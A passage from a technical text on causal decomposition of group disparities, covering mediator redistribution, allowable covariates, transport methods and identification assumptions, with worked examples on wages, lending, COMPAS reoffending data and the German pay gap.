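The gap between the groups' scores was about one standard deviation in both cohorts. But an extra standard deviation was associated with only about 0.06 more in log wages in the younger cohort, compared with 0.26 in the older one. Scores may matter less early in a career, when many high scorers have only just left college, or they may have mattered less for this generation. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the cohorts differ in both age and date of birth, but it does show that the 66%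 figure does not hold for test scores and wages in general.

### Years of schooling

Equalizing years of schooling would reduce the disparities much less than equalizing test scores. In the older cohort, the wage gap would shrink from −0.41 to −0.30 (0.04), or by 27%. The odds ratio for incarceration would fall from 3.53 to 3.22 (1.45), a reduction of 13%, and the health gap would shrink from −0.14 to −0.11 (0.22), a reduction of 16%. The last two estimates are so imprecise that they provide little evidence on their own.

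Jackson and VanderWeele suggest that the difference arises because the groups were further apart in scores than in schooling. White men averaged 13.3 years of schooling and Black men 12.6, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The schooling variable is also cruder, since it counts everyone with more than 16 years as having 16 and is missing for about a quarter of the men.

An analyst could easily overstate the importance of schooling from the incarceration figures. Controlling for childhood status alone lowers the odds ratio from 3.53 to 2.39, and adding years of schooling lowers it only slightly further, to 2.36. Someone who took the 2.36 as the result of equalizing schooling would expect a 46% reduction, but the marginal estimate is 13%.

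In VanderWeele and Robinson's own illustration, equalizing adult education would remove an even smaller share of the racial gap in body mass, only about 1%. This is consistent with the larger figure for wages, since an extra year of schooling may raise a person's pay without changing their weight.

### Allowable covariates

Whether to equalize scores within family backgrounds or across them is partly a question of fairness. John Jackson introduced a framework in 2021 that requires analysts to answer it openly by stating which covariates are allowable, meaning that they judge group differences in those covariates to be fair. They make this judgment separately for the outcome and for the intervention.

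Outcome-allowable covariates define the disparity. If age is one of them, the analyst compares groups with the same mix of ages, so any gap that comes from one group being older does not count. Intervention-allowable covariates determine which value of the mediator each person should get. All other variables are non-allowable. The analyst may still need to adjust for them as confounders, but they do not affect the size of the initial disparity or the assignment of the mediator.

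The blood pressure study by Jackson and colleagues uses all three categories. Age and sex are outcome-allowable, so the study measures the gap in uncontrolled blood pressure between Black and white patients with the same distribution of both. Blood pressure at the start is intervention-allowable because doctors should base treatment on clinical need. Neighborhood disadvantage may affect both treatment and later blood pressure, but it is non-allowable because it is no reason to give a patient less medication.

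They explain the calculation as a hypothetical experiment. Researchers enroll Black and white patients so that both groups match a chosen standard population in age and sex. They then randomly assign the patients in each group to one of two arms. In one arm, nothing changes. In the other, each Black patient gets a treatment drawn at random from the treatments given to white patients of the same age, sex and initial blood pressure, while white patients are treated as before. The disparity reduction is the difference between the racial gaps in the two arms.

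With v for the outcome-allowable covariates, w for the intervention-allowable ones and n for the rest, the average outcome for group B in the intervention arm is:

```
Σ  E[Y | m, n, w, v, b] × P(m | w, v, a) × P(n | w, v, b) × P(w | v, b) × P(v)
```

The sum runs over all values of the variables. The mediator values come from group A, given the allowable covariates. Group B keeps its own values of n and w, and P(v) comes from the standard population. The two earlier formulas are special cases, with family background in n for the marginal redistribution and in w for the conditional one.

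Applied to the wage data, the framework yields three answers, depending on how the analyst classifies childhood status:

| Childhood status is | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-allowable | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Allowable for the intervention only | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Allowable for the outcome | −0.30 | −0.11 |

The −0.22 follows from the linear model, and the other figures are Jackson and VanderWeele's. No statistical test can determine which row to use. An analyst who regards childhood poverty as an unfair reason for lower pay should use the top row. An analyst who wants to know what schools could achieve by treating children of similar backgrounds alike, without closing the gap between rich and poor, might prefer the middle row.

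The choice of covariates has similar consequences in lending. If a regulator treats income as outcome-allowable, the disparity in approvals includes only differences between applicants with equal incomes. This excludes any part of the gap that arises because one group earns less, so the measured disparity may look small even if the lender rejects many more applicants from that group.

### Estimators that respect the choice

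*The Importance of Equity Value Judgments and Estimator-Estimand Alignment in Measuring Disparity* (Chang, Nguyen and Jackson, 2023) argues that an estimator has to match the disparity and the intervention the analyst has chosen. An ordinary regression that includes every available covariate can easily estimate something else, as in the example of schooling and incarceration.

The formula is hard to apply in practice because it averages over a population that does not exist, in which group B has group A's mediator values but its own values of everything else. One solution is to reweight the people in group B to resemble this population. Among the imaginary school leavers, 20% of poor people in group B have high scores, and marginal redistribution would raise this to 66%. Each poor high scorer therefore gets a weight of 66/20 = 3.3, and each poor low scorer a weight of 34/80, or about 0.43.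 For richer people, the weights are 1.1 for high scorers and 0.85 for low scorers. The weighted share with good jobs is 44.8%, the same answer as before.

Weighting requires estimating how likely each person was to have their observed mediator value. This is easy with two score bands but hard with a continuous score and many covariates. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few unusual people, here poor people with high scores.

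Another approach is to model the outcome and predict what it would be with new mediator values. Robert Fairlie's 2005 method gives each member of the disadvantaged group the mediator value of a randomly matched member of the advantaged group, then averages the predicted outcomes. Jackson and colleagues generalize both kinds of methods to account for allowability.

They also propose "bridging" estimators, which avoid modeling the distribution of the mediator. The analyst instead constructs an artificial sample to stand in for the missing population. Other new estimators combine weights with a sequence of regressions and are "multiply robust", meaning that they still converge on the right answer when certain parts of the model are wrong. Several earlier estimators with similar protection, including those of Lundberg and of Yu and Elwert, work only for mediators with a limited number of distinct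 values, such as whether someone finished college. The new ones can also handle continuous mediators, such as test scores, and several mediators at once.

Jackson and colleagues recommend checking the weights before estimating any results. Analysts can check the average weight, which is exactly 1 in the school-leaver example, and compare the weighted distribution of the mediator and the covariates with the distribution the intervention is supposed to produce. If they find a mismatch, they can revise the model without knowing whether the revision will make the disparity reduction larger or smaller.

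## Random draws, rank-preserving maps and altered model inputs

A target distribution fixes how many people have each score, but not which people. Take again the lender whose model requires both a high score and a 10% down payment. In group B, 40% of applicants have high scores, 45% can make the down payment, and 30% have both. Redistribution raises the share with high scores to 70%, as in group A, but the new approval rate depends on who gets them:

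| Who gets the high scores | Approval rate, group B |
|---|---|
| Current high scorers keep theirs, and half of the low scorers, chosen at random, move up | 37.5% |
| Everyone has a 70% chance, whatever their score was before | 31.5% |
| People who can make the down payment come first | 45% |
| People who cannot make the down payment come first | 15% |

All four assignments produce the same distribution of scores, but they lead to different approval rates because a high score helps only applicants who can also make the down payment.

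Who in a group receives the high scores would not affect the group's average if a high score helped everyone equally. This was true of the imaginary school leavers, for whom a high score added 30 percentage points to anyone's chance of a good job. Jackson and VanderWeele make the same assumption about test scores and wages in their linear regressions, so their estimates would be the same whoever received the higher scores. Who receives which score also makes no difference to the average when the score alone determines the decision.

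### Drawing values at random

Most of the studies described so far use random draws, as in the hypothetical experiment with blood pressure medication. Each member of group B receives a value drawn at random from group A, or from comparable members of group A, regardless of her original value.

Smith, McClure and Long (2023), in *Path-specific causal decomposition analysis with multiple correlated mediator variables*, describe such a change as an intervention on a population rather than on individuals. They use a simulation procedure from earlier work by Sudharsanan and Bijlsma. The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from group, mediator and confounders, and another that predicts the mediator from group and confounders. The analyst then uses the mediator model to draw random values for everyone, first under existing conditions and then with group B's values drawn from group A's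 distribution. The analyst simulates outcomes for each set of values with the outcome model and compares the group gaps in the two simulated populations. Repeating this many times averages out the randomness of the draws.

When there are several mediators, the result can depend on whether they are drawn together or separately. Suppose half of group A's applicants have both a high score and a down payment, and the other half have neither. If each applicant in group B receives both values from the same person in group A, the lender's model approves 50% of them. If the score and the down payment are drawn separately, only 25% end up with both.

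Smith and colleagues criticize an Indonesian study of rural and urban life expectancy for modeling blood pressure, body mass and smoking separately. Separate models can bias the estimated contribution of each mediator if the mediators remain correlated after adjustment. Smith and colleagues instead draw all the mediators from a joint distribution. This assumes that the remaining correlation is equally strong in both groups, which they regard as the assumption that needs the most care.

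Even with a single mediator, the same target can help some people and harm others. Devick, Valeri and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Body Mass Index at Diagnosis on Black-White Disparities*, studied survival after colorectal cancer. Their calculation gave Black patients body mass values drawn from the distribution among white patients with the same covariates. The results suggested longer survival for elderly and low-income Black patients but shorter survival for young and high-income ones, a difference that an average over all Black patients would have hidden. This is plausible because weight and survival are not simply related, and some studies have found that overweight patients live longer than patients of normal weight.

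### Prevalence, effect and selection

Random draws also break any link between who receives something and who benefits from it. Suppose half the members of group B would gain 0.6 points on some outcome from a training program, the rest would gain nothing, and only those who would gain take part. The average benefit across the group is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If a random draw reassigns the places and the participation rate stays at 50%, half of the places go to people who gain nothing, and the average benefit falls to 0.15.

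The share of the group taking part has not changed, so a comparison of participation rates would miss the loss entirely. Yu and Elwert object to random redistribution for this reason: it equalizes the groups' rates and shuffles the disadvantaged group at the same time. They propose splitting the gap into four parts instead:

```
baseline:    E_a[Y⁰] − E_b[Y⁰]
prevalence:  E_b[τ] × (P_a − P_b)
effect:      P_a × (E_a[τ] − E_b[τ])
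selection:   Cov_a(D, τ) − Cov_b(D, τ)
```

The subscripts a and b mark the group. Y⁰ is a person's outcome without the treatment, τ is what she would gain from it, D is 1 if she receives the treatment and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the group that receives it. The covariance Cov(D, τ) is positive if the people who would gain most are more likely to be treated. In the training program it is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is the amount the shuffle removes.

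Each part except the baseline corresponds to one step of a hypothetical intervention. Shuffling the treatment within each group removes selection. Giving group B treatment values drawn at random from group A then removes the difference in prevalence. Finally, withdrawing the treatment from everyone removes the difference in effects, and the remaining gap is the baseline.

Suppose 70% of group A take part in training. Random draws from group A would raise group B's participation from 50% to 70% but lower its average benefit from 0.30 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In Yu and Elwert's terms, higher prevalence adds 0.06 and the loss of selection subtracts 0.15, for a net change of −0.09.

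If the program kept its present participants and admitted another 20% of the group, the average benefit would stay at 0.30, because everyone who can gain is already taking part. Neither figure predicts this result. The prevalence component isolates one mechanism behind a gap, but its calculation gives new participants the group's average gain, and a real expansion may attract people who gain more or less.

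Yu and Elwert applied their method to the income gap between people from richer and poorer families. They used 2,008 high school graduates from the survey that Jackson and VanderWeele had used, and compared the top 40% by parental income with the bottom 40%. By age 29, 34% of the richer group and 9% of the poorer group had finished college. Between ages 35 and 44, the richer group's incomes ranked 21 percentiles higher on average.

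Randomly reassigning college degrees within each group would widen this gap by about 7%. Equalizing graduation rates after that would remove about 15% of the original gap. The difference in average effects was not statistically significant. The baseline, which is the gap that would exist even if nobody had finished college, was nearly 90% of the original gap.

The shuffle widens the gap because selection worked in opposite directions in the two groups. In the poorer group, people who stood to gain more from college were more likely to finish it, while in the richer group such people were less likely to finish. This fits an older suggestion in sociology that poorer students go to college for the economic return and richer students because it is expected of them. The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence for prevalence, because the selection estimate was statistically significant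 with all three machine-learning methods but not with conventional regression, while the prevalence estimate was significant with all four methods.

The simpler calculation, a single random redistribution of degrees, would remove the favorable selection among poorer students, so it understates how much the difference in graduation rates contributes to the gap. When Yu and Elwert equalized graduation rates only among people with the same test scores, the gap shrank much less, by between 3% and 6%.

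### Keeping everyone's rank

A rank-preserving map sends each person to the same percentile of the target distribution. Someone at the 30th percentile of group B receives the score found at the 30th percentile of group A. If F_b(x) is the share of group B with a score of x or less, and Q_a(u) is the score that a share u of group A does not exceed, then:

```
new score = Q_a( F_b(x) )
```

Suppose credit scores are normally distributed, with an average of 640 and a standard deviation of 80 in group B, and an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 60 in group A. An applicant from group B with a score of 720 is one standard deviation above her group's average, so her new score is 760, which is one standard deviation above group A's. An applicant from group B with a score of 560 is one standard deviation below the average and moves to 640. The lower-scoring applicant gains 80 points and the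 higher-scoring one gains 40, because group A's scores are less spread out.

For the lender with three score bands, the map moves 30% of group B from the low band to the middle one and another 30% from the middle band to the high one. Everyone else stays put. Random draws produce the same final distribution but move 16% of the group to a lower band. (The bands alone do not determine which of the low scorers should move up. For that, the analyst needs the underlying scores or some rule for breaking ties.)

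The rank-preserving map may be more realistic than random draws in that it does not take good scores away from people who have them, which few real programs would do. But it also assumes that nobody overtakes anybody else, and a program aimed at the weakest applicants would be designed to change the ranking. Marginal redistribution by random draws erases the link between poverty and test scores within group B, while a rank-preserving map over the whole group raises scores but leaves poor children near the bottom of the distribution, where they were before.

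The map also gives each person one definite new value, which makes it attractive for fairness criteria that apply to individuals. Applying it to recorded scores in hiring means converting scores by group, which raises separate legal questions.

### Moving several mediators

The rank-preserving map has the smallest average squared change of all the ways to turn one distribution of scores into another. Optimal transport extends this idea to several variables. The analyst chooses a measure of distance between two people's profiles, then looks for the assignment that reaches the target distribution with the smallest total distance between original and assigned profiles. With several variables there is no single ranking to preserve, so the result depends on the distance measure, which includes a choice of how many points of credit score count as much as $10,000 of down payment.

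Another weakness of optimal transport is that it moves a whole profile at once and ignores which variables influence which, as Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*. The method may therefore pair an income with a credit score in a way that distorts the causal relationship between the two.

Sequential transport moves the mediators one at a time, with causes before effects. Suppose income affects credit scores, and an applicant from group B earns $40,000 and has a score of 640. The calculation has two steps:

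1. Her income is at the 30th percentile for group B. The 30th percentile for group A is $55,000, so that becomes her new income.
2. Her score is at the 60th percentile among people in group B who earn $40,000. The 60th percentile among people in group A who earn $55,000 is 690, so that becomes her new score.

In symbols, with x₁ for income, x₂ for the score and x₁* for the new income:

```
x₁* = Q_a( F_b(x₁) )
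x₂* = Q_a( F_b(x₂ | x₁) | x₁* )
```

Few applicants earn exactly $40,000, so the method estimates these percentiles by giving more weight to people with similar incomes. For categorical variables, such as the type of criminal charge, it estimates each person's probability of being in each category, moves these probabilities toward the other group's, and converts the result back into a category.

The order in which mediators are moved can greatly change the estimate for one person. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated 500 people with two mediators and an outcome that was linear in both. For one of these people, moving the first mediator before the second changed the predicted outcome by −0.4, while moving the second first changed it by +1.4. Ordinary optimal transport gave +1.3. The average change across the group should be 1 with any of these maps, because the average of a linear outcome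 depends only on the mediators' averages. A group estimate that stays the same across maps is therefore little evidence that the estimate for any one member can be trusted.

### Reoffending in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime. The news organization ProPublica published an analysis of it in 2016, and researchers have since used the data to test fairness methods. Fernandes Machado and colleagues used the data but not the tool's scores. Their outcome is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, so they study a disparity in recorded behavior, not in COMPAS's predictions.

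The analysis compared non-white with white defendants. The mediators were age, criminal history (including juvenile offenses) and the seriousness of the charge. Sequential transport gave each non-white defendant a new profile of mediator values, based on the distribution among white defendants. Two random forests, which average many decision trees, predicted reoffending from these profiles, one trained on data from non-white defendants and the other on data from white defendants.

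The first forest's predictions fell by an average of 6 percentage points when the new profiles replaced the old ones. Fernandes Machado and colleagues attribute this part of the disparity to the mediators. Switching to the second forest while keeping the new profiles lowered the predictions by another 2 points. The researchers put the mediators' share of the disparity at about two-thirds. The rounded figures give three-quarters, but rounding could account for the difference.

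The method moves one variable at a time, so it can also measure how much each step changes the prediction. Prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge contributed most, and age contributed modestly.

The study repeated the analysis with five other methods, which divided the disparity very differently:

| Method | Through mediators | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
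| Optimal transport | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Optimal transport with a smoothing penalty | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Quantile-preserving adjustment | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Normalizing flows (a type of neural network) | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Linear mediation analysis | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

In principle, the choice of map should not affect the averages here. The forests use only the mediators, and the transport methods move all of them, so a forest's average prediction depends only on the final mix of profiles. Any map that exactly reproduced white defendants' mix of profiles would give the same average, and so would random draws of whole profiles. The disagreement must therefore come from how closely each method reproduces that mix, or from how each models the outcome.

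The smoothing penalty, for example, replaces each person's profile with a weighted average of several profiles from the other group, and these averages vary less than the original profiles. One method attributes the whole disparity to the mediators and another attributes none of it, so the two-thirds figure is best treated as a result of the method that produced it, not as an established fact about the defendants.

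Fernandes Machado and colleagues say that their calculation does not estimate the causal effect of race. Their diagram shows no causes of race, but they describe this as a convention. A causal reading would require, among other things, that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediators and reoffending. Without such assumptions, the calculation describes how an observed difference is associated with differences in age, record and charge. It also depends on the diagram, since a wrong arrow changes which people the method compares at each step.

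### Altering the inputs of a fixed model

An older approach starts from the classifier instead of from the other group. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) addresses the case where a model performs worse for one group and the organization using it cannot or will not retrain it. The method searches for a change in the distribution of that group's inputs that would eliminate the difference in performance. Wang, Ustun and Calmon call the result a "counterfactual distribution", but it need not match the distribution of the other group or of any real population.

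Suppose a lender's model approves all applicants with high scores and rejects the rest. It rejects 20% of the group A applicants who would repay a loan. In group B, 40% of applicants have high scores. Of the group B applicants, 90% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers would repay. The model therefore rejects half of the group B applicants who would repay, because they have low scores.

In group A, 70% of people have high scores. To match that share, the lender could pick half of group B's low scorers at random and enter high scores for them. The model would then reject 25% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 20% in group A. To lower group B's rate to 20%, the lender would have to change the scores of 60% of the low scorers, which would leave 76% of group B with high scores. This share is higher than group A's because the lender is equalizing an error rate, which depends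 on how scores relate to repayment in each group. To equalize approval rates, the lender would need to raise group B's share only to 70%.

The method finds such a distribution with a descent algorithm, which changes the inputs in small steps, each chosen to reduce the disparity. It then uses the result to build a preprocessor, a program that alters the disadvantaged group's inputs before they reach the model. In experiments on real-world datasets, Wang, Ustun and Calmon found that the preprocessor could repair several kinds of disparity without a significant loss of accuracy.

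In the lending example, changing the scores raises the share of correct decisions in group B from 60% to 67%, because most of the newly approved applicants would repay. But it also raises the default rate among approved applicants from 10% to 24%. A preprocessor could do better than this random choice by using other information to choose whose scores to change, but only if that information helped to predict repayment.

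Later researchers also altered inputs, but mostly took the other group's distribution as the target. In 2020, Plečko and Meinshausen proposed adapting data with a method that preserves each person's quantile, now available as the software package fairadapt. The same year, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson introduced FlipTest, which uses optimal transport to test models for unfairness. In 2024, De Lara and colleagues developed a general theory of counterfactuals based on transport. Sequential transport belongs to this line of work, and Fernandes Machado and colleagues suggest extending it to targets set by a policy, which need not resemble either group's present distribution.

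## What must be assumed to estimate the result from data

An analyst who has only records has to use group B's high scorers to predict how its low scorers would fare with high scores, because she cannot change anyone's score and observe the result. This prediction requires four assumptions.

### Four assumptions

Let M be the mediator value a person actually has, and Y(m) the outcome she would have if that value were m. Let x be her recorded background, such as her parents' income. The sign ⫫ means "is statistically independent of".

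```
consistency:                Y = Y(m)  if  M = m
no interference:            Yᵢ(m₁, ..., mₙ) = Yᵢ(mᵢ)
no unmeasured confounding:  Y(m) ⫫ M | x, b
overlap:                    P(m | x, b) > 0  wherever  P(m | a) > 0  and  P(x | b) > 0
```

Consistency means that a score has the same consequences whether a person already had it or got it through the intervention. This assumption can fail if the intervention merely adds points to a credit file.

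No interference means that a person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's scores. Without this assumption, Y(m) would have no single value, because it would vary with those scores. A lender with a fixed sum to lend violates the assumption, and so may any program large enough to change a whole market.

No unmeasured confounding means that, among members of group B with the same recorded background, high scorers would not have done better on average than low scorers if both had received the same score. The data cannot confirm this because they don't show the outcomes people would have had with different scores. The assumption has to hold only within group B, since the calculation uses group A's actual scores and average outcome and does not estimate how different scores would change outcomes in group A.

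Overlap means that, for every background in group B, some people must already have each score the intervention would assign. If no poor applicant in group B has a score above 750, the records cannot show how a poor applicant with a score that high would repay, and a regression will extrapolate. Unlike confounding, a lack of overlap is visible in the data. For conditional redistribution, Jackson and colleagues also require that everyone in group B have counterparts in group A. If no one in group A has a particular income, the intervention cannot equalize the two groups' scores at that income.

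The assumptions above don't require the analyst to know why the groups differ in the mediator. *Nonparametric estimation of the interventional disparity indirect effect among the exposed* (Rytgaard, Møller and Gerds, 2023) explains how not knowing this limits the interpretation of the estimate. In one of its examples, heart failure patients with low incomes are less likely to start drug treatment than similar patients with high incomes. Assumptions like those above are enough to estimate how the poorer patients' survival would change if they started treatment as often as the richer ones. But the difference in treatment may be due partly to drug prices and partly to how often people see a doctor, and making the drugs free would remove only the part due to price. To interpret the estimate as the effect of free drugs, the analyst must also assume that no unmeasured factor links income to treatment.

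### Deriving the formula

Suppose everyone in group B receives a score drawn at random from group A's distribution. Three steps lead from this hypothetical change to a formula that uses only recorded data.

1. Sort group B by background and by the score each person draws. The intervention leaves backgrounds alone, so the share with background x is still P(x | b). The draw ignores background, so the share drawing m is P(m | a) at every x. The group's average outcome is therefore

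```
Σₓ Σₘ  E[Y(m) | x, b] × P(m | a) × P(x | b)
```

2. The term E[Y(m) | x, b] is an average over everyone in group B with background x, including people whose actual score is not m. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the people who do have that score have the same average:

```
E[Y(m) | x, b]  =  E[Y(m) | M = m, x, b]
```

3. By consistency, Y(m) is the recorded outcome of the people with score m, and overlap guarantees that there are such people. This gives

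```
Σₓ Σₘ  E[Y | m, x, b] × P(m | a) × P(x | b)
```

The result is the formula for marginal redistribution. For conditional redistribution, P(m | x, a) takes the place of P(m | a).

The groups' backgrounds may differ by any amount, because the formula keeps group B's own backgrounds. A confounder may come before group membership or partly result from it, as when discrimination in childhood affects both schooling and later health. But x must not include consequences of the mediator. If the mediator is education, adjusting for adult income would hide any effect education has by raising income.

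An analyst who leaves out background makes a specific mistake. She uses the average outcome of everyone in group B with score m, which is

```
E[Y | m, b]  =  Σₓ  E[Y | m, x, b] × P(x | m, b)
```

The last term is the mix of backgrounds among people who already have that score. If most high scorers are wealthy, she is also assuming that most of the people she moves into the high band become wealthy, yet she attributes the whole improvement to the score.

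### A score with no effect

Suppose wealth raises both credit scores and repayment, and the score has no effect on repayment. All wealthy borrowers have high scores, and 80% of them repay. All other borrowers have low scores, and 40% repay. Wealthy borrowers make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

```
repayment, group A  =  0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4  =  0.72
repayment, group B  =  0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4  =  0.56
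```

An analyst with no data on wealth sees that 80% of group B's high scorers repay, compared with 40% of its low scorers. She calculates that group B's repayment rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 if its scores were distributed like group A's, and concludes that the gap would close. But the new scores would not change anyone's chance of repaying, so group B's rate would stay at 0.56 and the gap at 0.16. A larger sample would make her more confident in her estimate without correcting the error.

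Recording wealth would not fix this analysis, because there is no overlap. The formula needs the repayment rate of high scorers who are not wealthy, and there are none. Suppose instead that one in ten wealthy borrowers has a low score and one in ten of the others has a high one. Then 74% of group A and 42% of group B have high scores. If the analyst ignored wealth, she would predict a repayment rate of 0.66 for group B and a gap of only 0.06. If she adjusted for it, she would find that high and low scorers of equal wealth repay equally often, and would correctly predict 0.56.

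### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, a preprint from March 2026, Rajamanickam studied 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The decomposition used a subsample of 30,000 applications and starts from an estimated gap of 7.9 points. It attributes 6.1 points, about 77%, to four financial mediators: debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. Rajamanickam calls the other 1.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) a lower bound on direct discrimination.

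The preprint acknowledges that inherited wealth, neighborhood disinvestment and other unmeasured factors affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. Rajamanickam nevertheless argues that such confounding does no harm. In place of the usual assumption, the preprint assumes that group membership is as good as random among applicants from similar neighborhoods. With g for the group and Y(g, m) for the decision an applicant would get with that group status and those finances, the proof contains these two lines:

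```
E[Y(g, m) | x]  =  E[Y(g, m) | g, x]
                =  E[Y | g, m, x]
```

The first line follows from the assumption about group membership. The second does not follow from consistency and overlap, which Rajamanickam uses to justify it. Its left side is an average over everyone in the group with background x, while its right side covers only those who actually have finances m. Treating the two averages as equal requires assuming, as in step 2 of the derivation above, that no unmeasured factor affects both finances and decisions. The proof therefore relies on an assumption that Rajamanickam says it does not need.

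A small example shows that the assumption matters. Suppose half of each group have wealthy parents. Lenders ignore debts and refuse 10% of applicants with wealthy parents and 30% of the others, so they refuse 20% of each group. In group A, everyone with wealthy parents and 60% of the others have light debts. In group B, 80% of those with wealthy parents and none of the others have light debts. Wealthy parents are equally common in both groups, so the preprint's assumptions hold.

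In group B, lenders refuse 10% of applicants with light debts, all of whom have wealthy parents, and 26.7% of the rest. In group A, 80% of applicants have light debts. If group B had the same distribution of debts as group A, the formula predicts that its refusal rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 26.7% = 13.3%. The formula attributes a fall of 6.7 points to the change in debts, even though debts have no effect on whether lenders refuse anyone.

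Even the preprint's conditions probably do not hold for real applicants. The only background covariates are the median income and minority share of the applicant's census tract, and Black and white applicants from similar tracts are unlikely to have inherited equal wealth.

The data also contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred each applicant's score band from the interest rate if the lender made the loan and from the lender's stated reason if it refused. The variable therefore depends partly on the decision it is used to explain. If a lender overcharged a Black borrower because of her race, the data would show her as having worse credit, and the discrimination would count toward the mediators' share. Rajamanickam expects errors in this variable to make that share look too small. Random errors often have this effect, but errors related to the outcome can bias the estimate in either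 direction. In the preprint's breakdown, the inferred scores account for 1.6 of the 6.1 points. The other three mediators come from the reported application data.

The 77% can still be read as an association. Black applicants had heavier debts, lower incomes and larger loans relative to the value of the property. Reweighting the Black applicants to match the recorded finances of white applicants from similar tracts would lower their refusal rate by about 6 points. This reduction is the "explained" part of a decomposition, with the added problem that the scores are inferred. It would predict the effect of improving Black applicants' finances only if the two tract variables accounted for every common cause of finances and refusals.

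The remaining 1.9 points also don't set a minimum for discrimination, since savings or employment history could account for some or all of them. Rajamanickam calculates that an unmeasured factor could eliminate the remainder if it were associated with both race and refusal, with a risk ratio of about 1.7 for each.

### Regression, weighting and doubly robust estimators

Even when the assumptions hold, the analyst must estimate average outcomes for combinations of score and background that few people have. She can use regression, weighting or both.

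*Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (Park, Kang and Lee, 2021) compares several estimators. The regression method that Jackson and VanderWeele used for test scores produces small standard errors and is usually easy to apply. But it needs extra algebra if the mediator's effect differs between groups, and it can be biased when the mediator or the outcome is a yes-or-no variable.

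Assuming that a mediator has the same effect in every group can change the estimate considerably. Park, Qin and Lee (2020), in *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research*, estimated how much of the gap in cardiovascular health between Black women and white men would disappear if Black women had white men's levels of education and perceived discrimination. The estimate was 59.4% when they assumed discrimination had the same effect in every group, and 47.0% when they let the effect differ. Discrimination was more strongly related to poor health among white men than among Black women, so the simpler model overstated what Black women would gain from facing less of it.

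One estimator takes the white men's education and discrimination scores and predicts how healthy Black women with the same scores would be. This avoids having to model the mediators, which helps when there are many of them. But the method does have to model the confounders, so it loses this advantage when there are more confounders than mediators.

A doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with weights. It takes the regression's prediction and adds a weighted average of the regression's errors. Consider again the borrowers whose wealth and scores mostly go together. A regression that leaves out wealth predicts a repayment rate of 0.661 for group B. Suppose the weights do take wealth into account, so that each person's weight is P(m | a) / P(m | x, b):

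| Borrowers in group B | Share of group | Weight | Actual minus predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, high score | 36% | 0.82 | 0.057 |
| Not wealthy, high score | 6% | 7.40 | −0.343 |
| Wealthy, low score | 4% | 2.60 | 0.372 |
| Not wealthy, low score | 54% | 0.29 | −0.028 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives −0.101, which corrects the prediction to the correct value of 0.56. If the regression had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero within every row, so the correction would have left the prediction unchanged. The estimate is therefore right if either the regression or the weights are right.

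Rytgaard and colleagues developed an estimator of this kind for interventions that target only the disadvantaged group. It uses targeted minimum loss-based estimation, which adjusts the initial predictions using their weighted errors. Those predictions can come from flexible machine-learning methods. One of Jackson and colleagues' estimators has four stages, each with its own regression and weights, and only one of them has to be right at each stage. But no estimator can adjust for a confounder that is missing from the data. If nobody had recorded the borrowers' wealth, both the regression and the weights would have been wrong.

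### Simulating the German pay gap

With many mediators, an analyst can simulate the intervention. Didden did this in the study of pay in western Germany, which covered 6,182 women and 5,742 men with earnings. Women averaged €16.96 an hour and men €21.94. The ten mediators were two measures of education, work experience, time with the current employer, full-time work, flexible hours, industry, the job's prestige, and whether the job required a degree or involved managing others.

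As in the simulations by Smith, McClure and Long, fitted models generate random mediator values and then an outcome for each person. The mediators that the intervention changes are drawn from their target distribution, and the others from the distribution in the person's own group. Age, migration background and the presence of a child in the household stay at each person's actual values.

Didden averaged 300 rounds of simulation, and repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 resampled datasets to obtain confidence intervals. The results depend heavily on whose working lives change:

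| Intervention | Reduction in the log wage gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both sexes get the whole sample's distribution of all ten mediators | 85.6% | 69.4% to 104.0% |
| Women get men's job characteristics and experience, given age and education | 71.2% | 63.4% to 80.2% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's rate of full-time work | 29.8% | 20.2% to 40.0% |
| Women get men's work experience, given age and education | 26.5% | 20.9% to 32.6% |

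In the first intervention, the source of the 86% figure, about 59% of the reduction comes from men earning less. For full-time work alone, the share is 90%. The second intervention leaves men's wages unchanged, so it better shows what women could gain. All these percentages refer to the gap in log wages and may not hold for the gap in euros.

In the sample, 90% of men and 40% of women worked full-time, and the intervention on full-time work would lower men's rate to 64%. The only evidence on what the additional part-timers would earn comes from the 10% of men who already worked part-time. If many of those men had poor health or other disadvantages that also reduced their pay, the simulation overstates how much other men would lose. Didden suggests instead that these men earn less because employers take part-time work by a man as a sign of weak commitment. If so, the penalty might shrink as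 more men worked part-time, and wages from 2017 would be a poor guide to the result.

Didden states that unmeasured common causes of the mediators, such as individual skills, should not bias the results. This holds only if skills affect pay entirely through the ten mediators. Two people with the same education, experience and type of job may still earn different amounts because one is better at the work, and skill would then be an unmeasured confounder. The analysis adjusts for only three background variables, so the 71% and 86% figures depend on a strong version of the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding.

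### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

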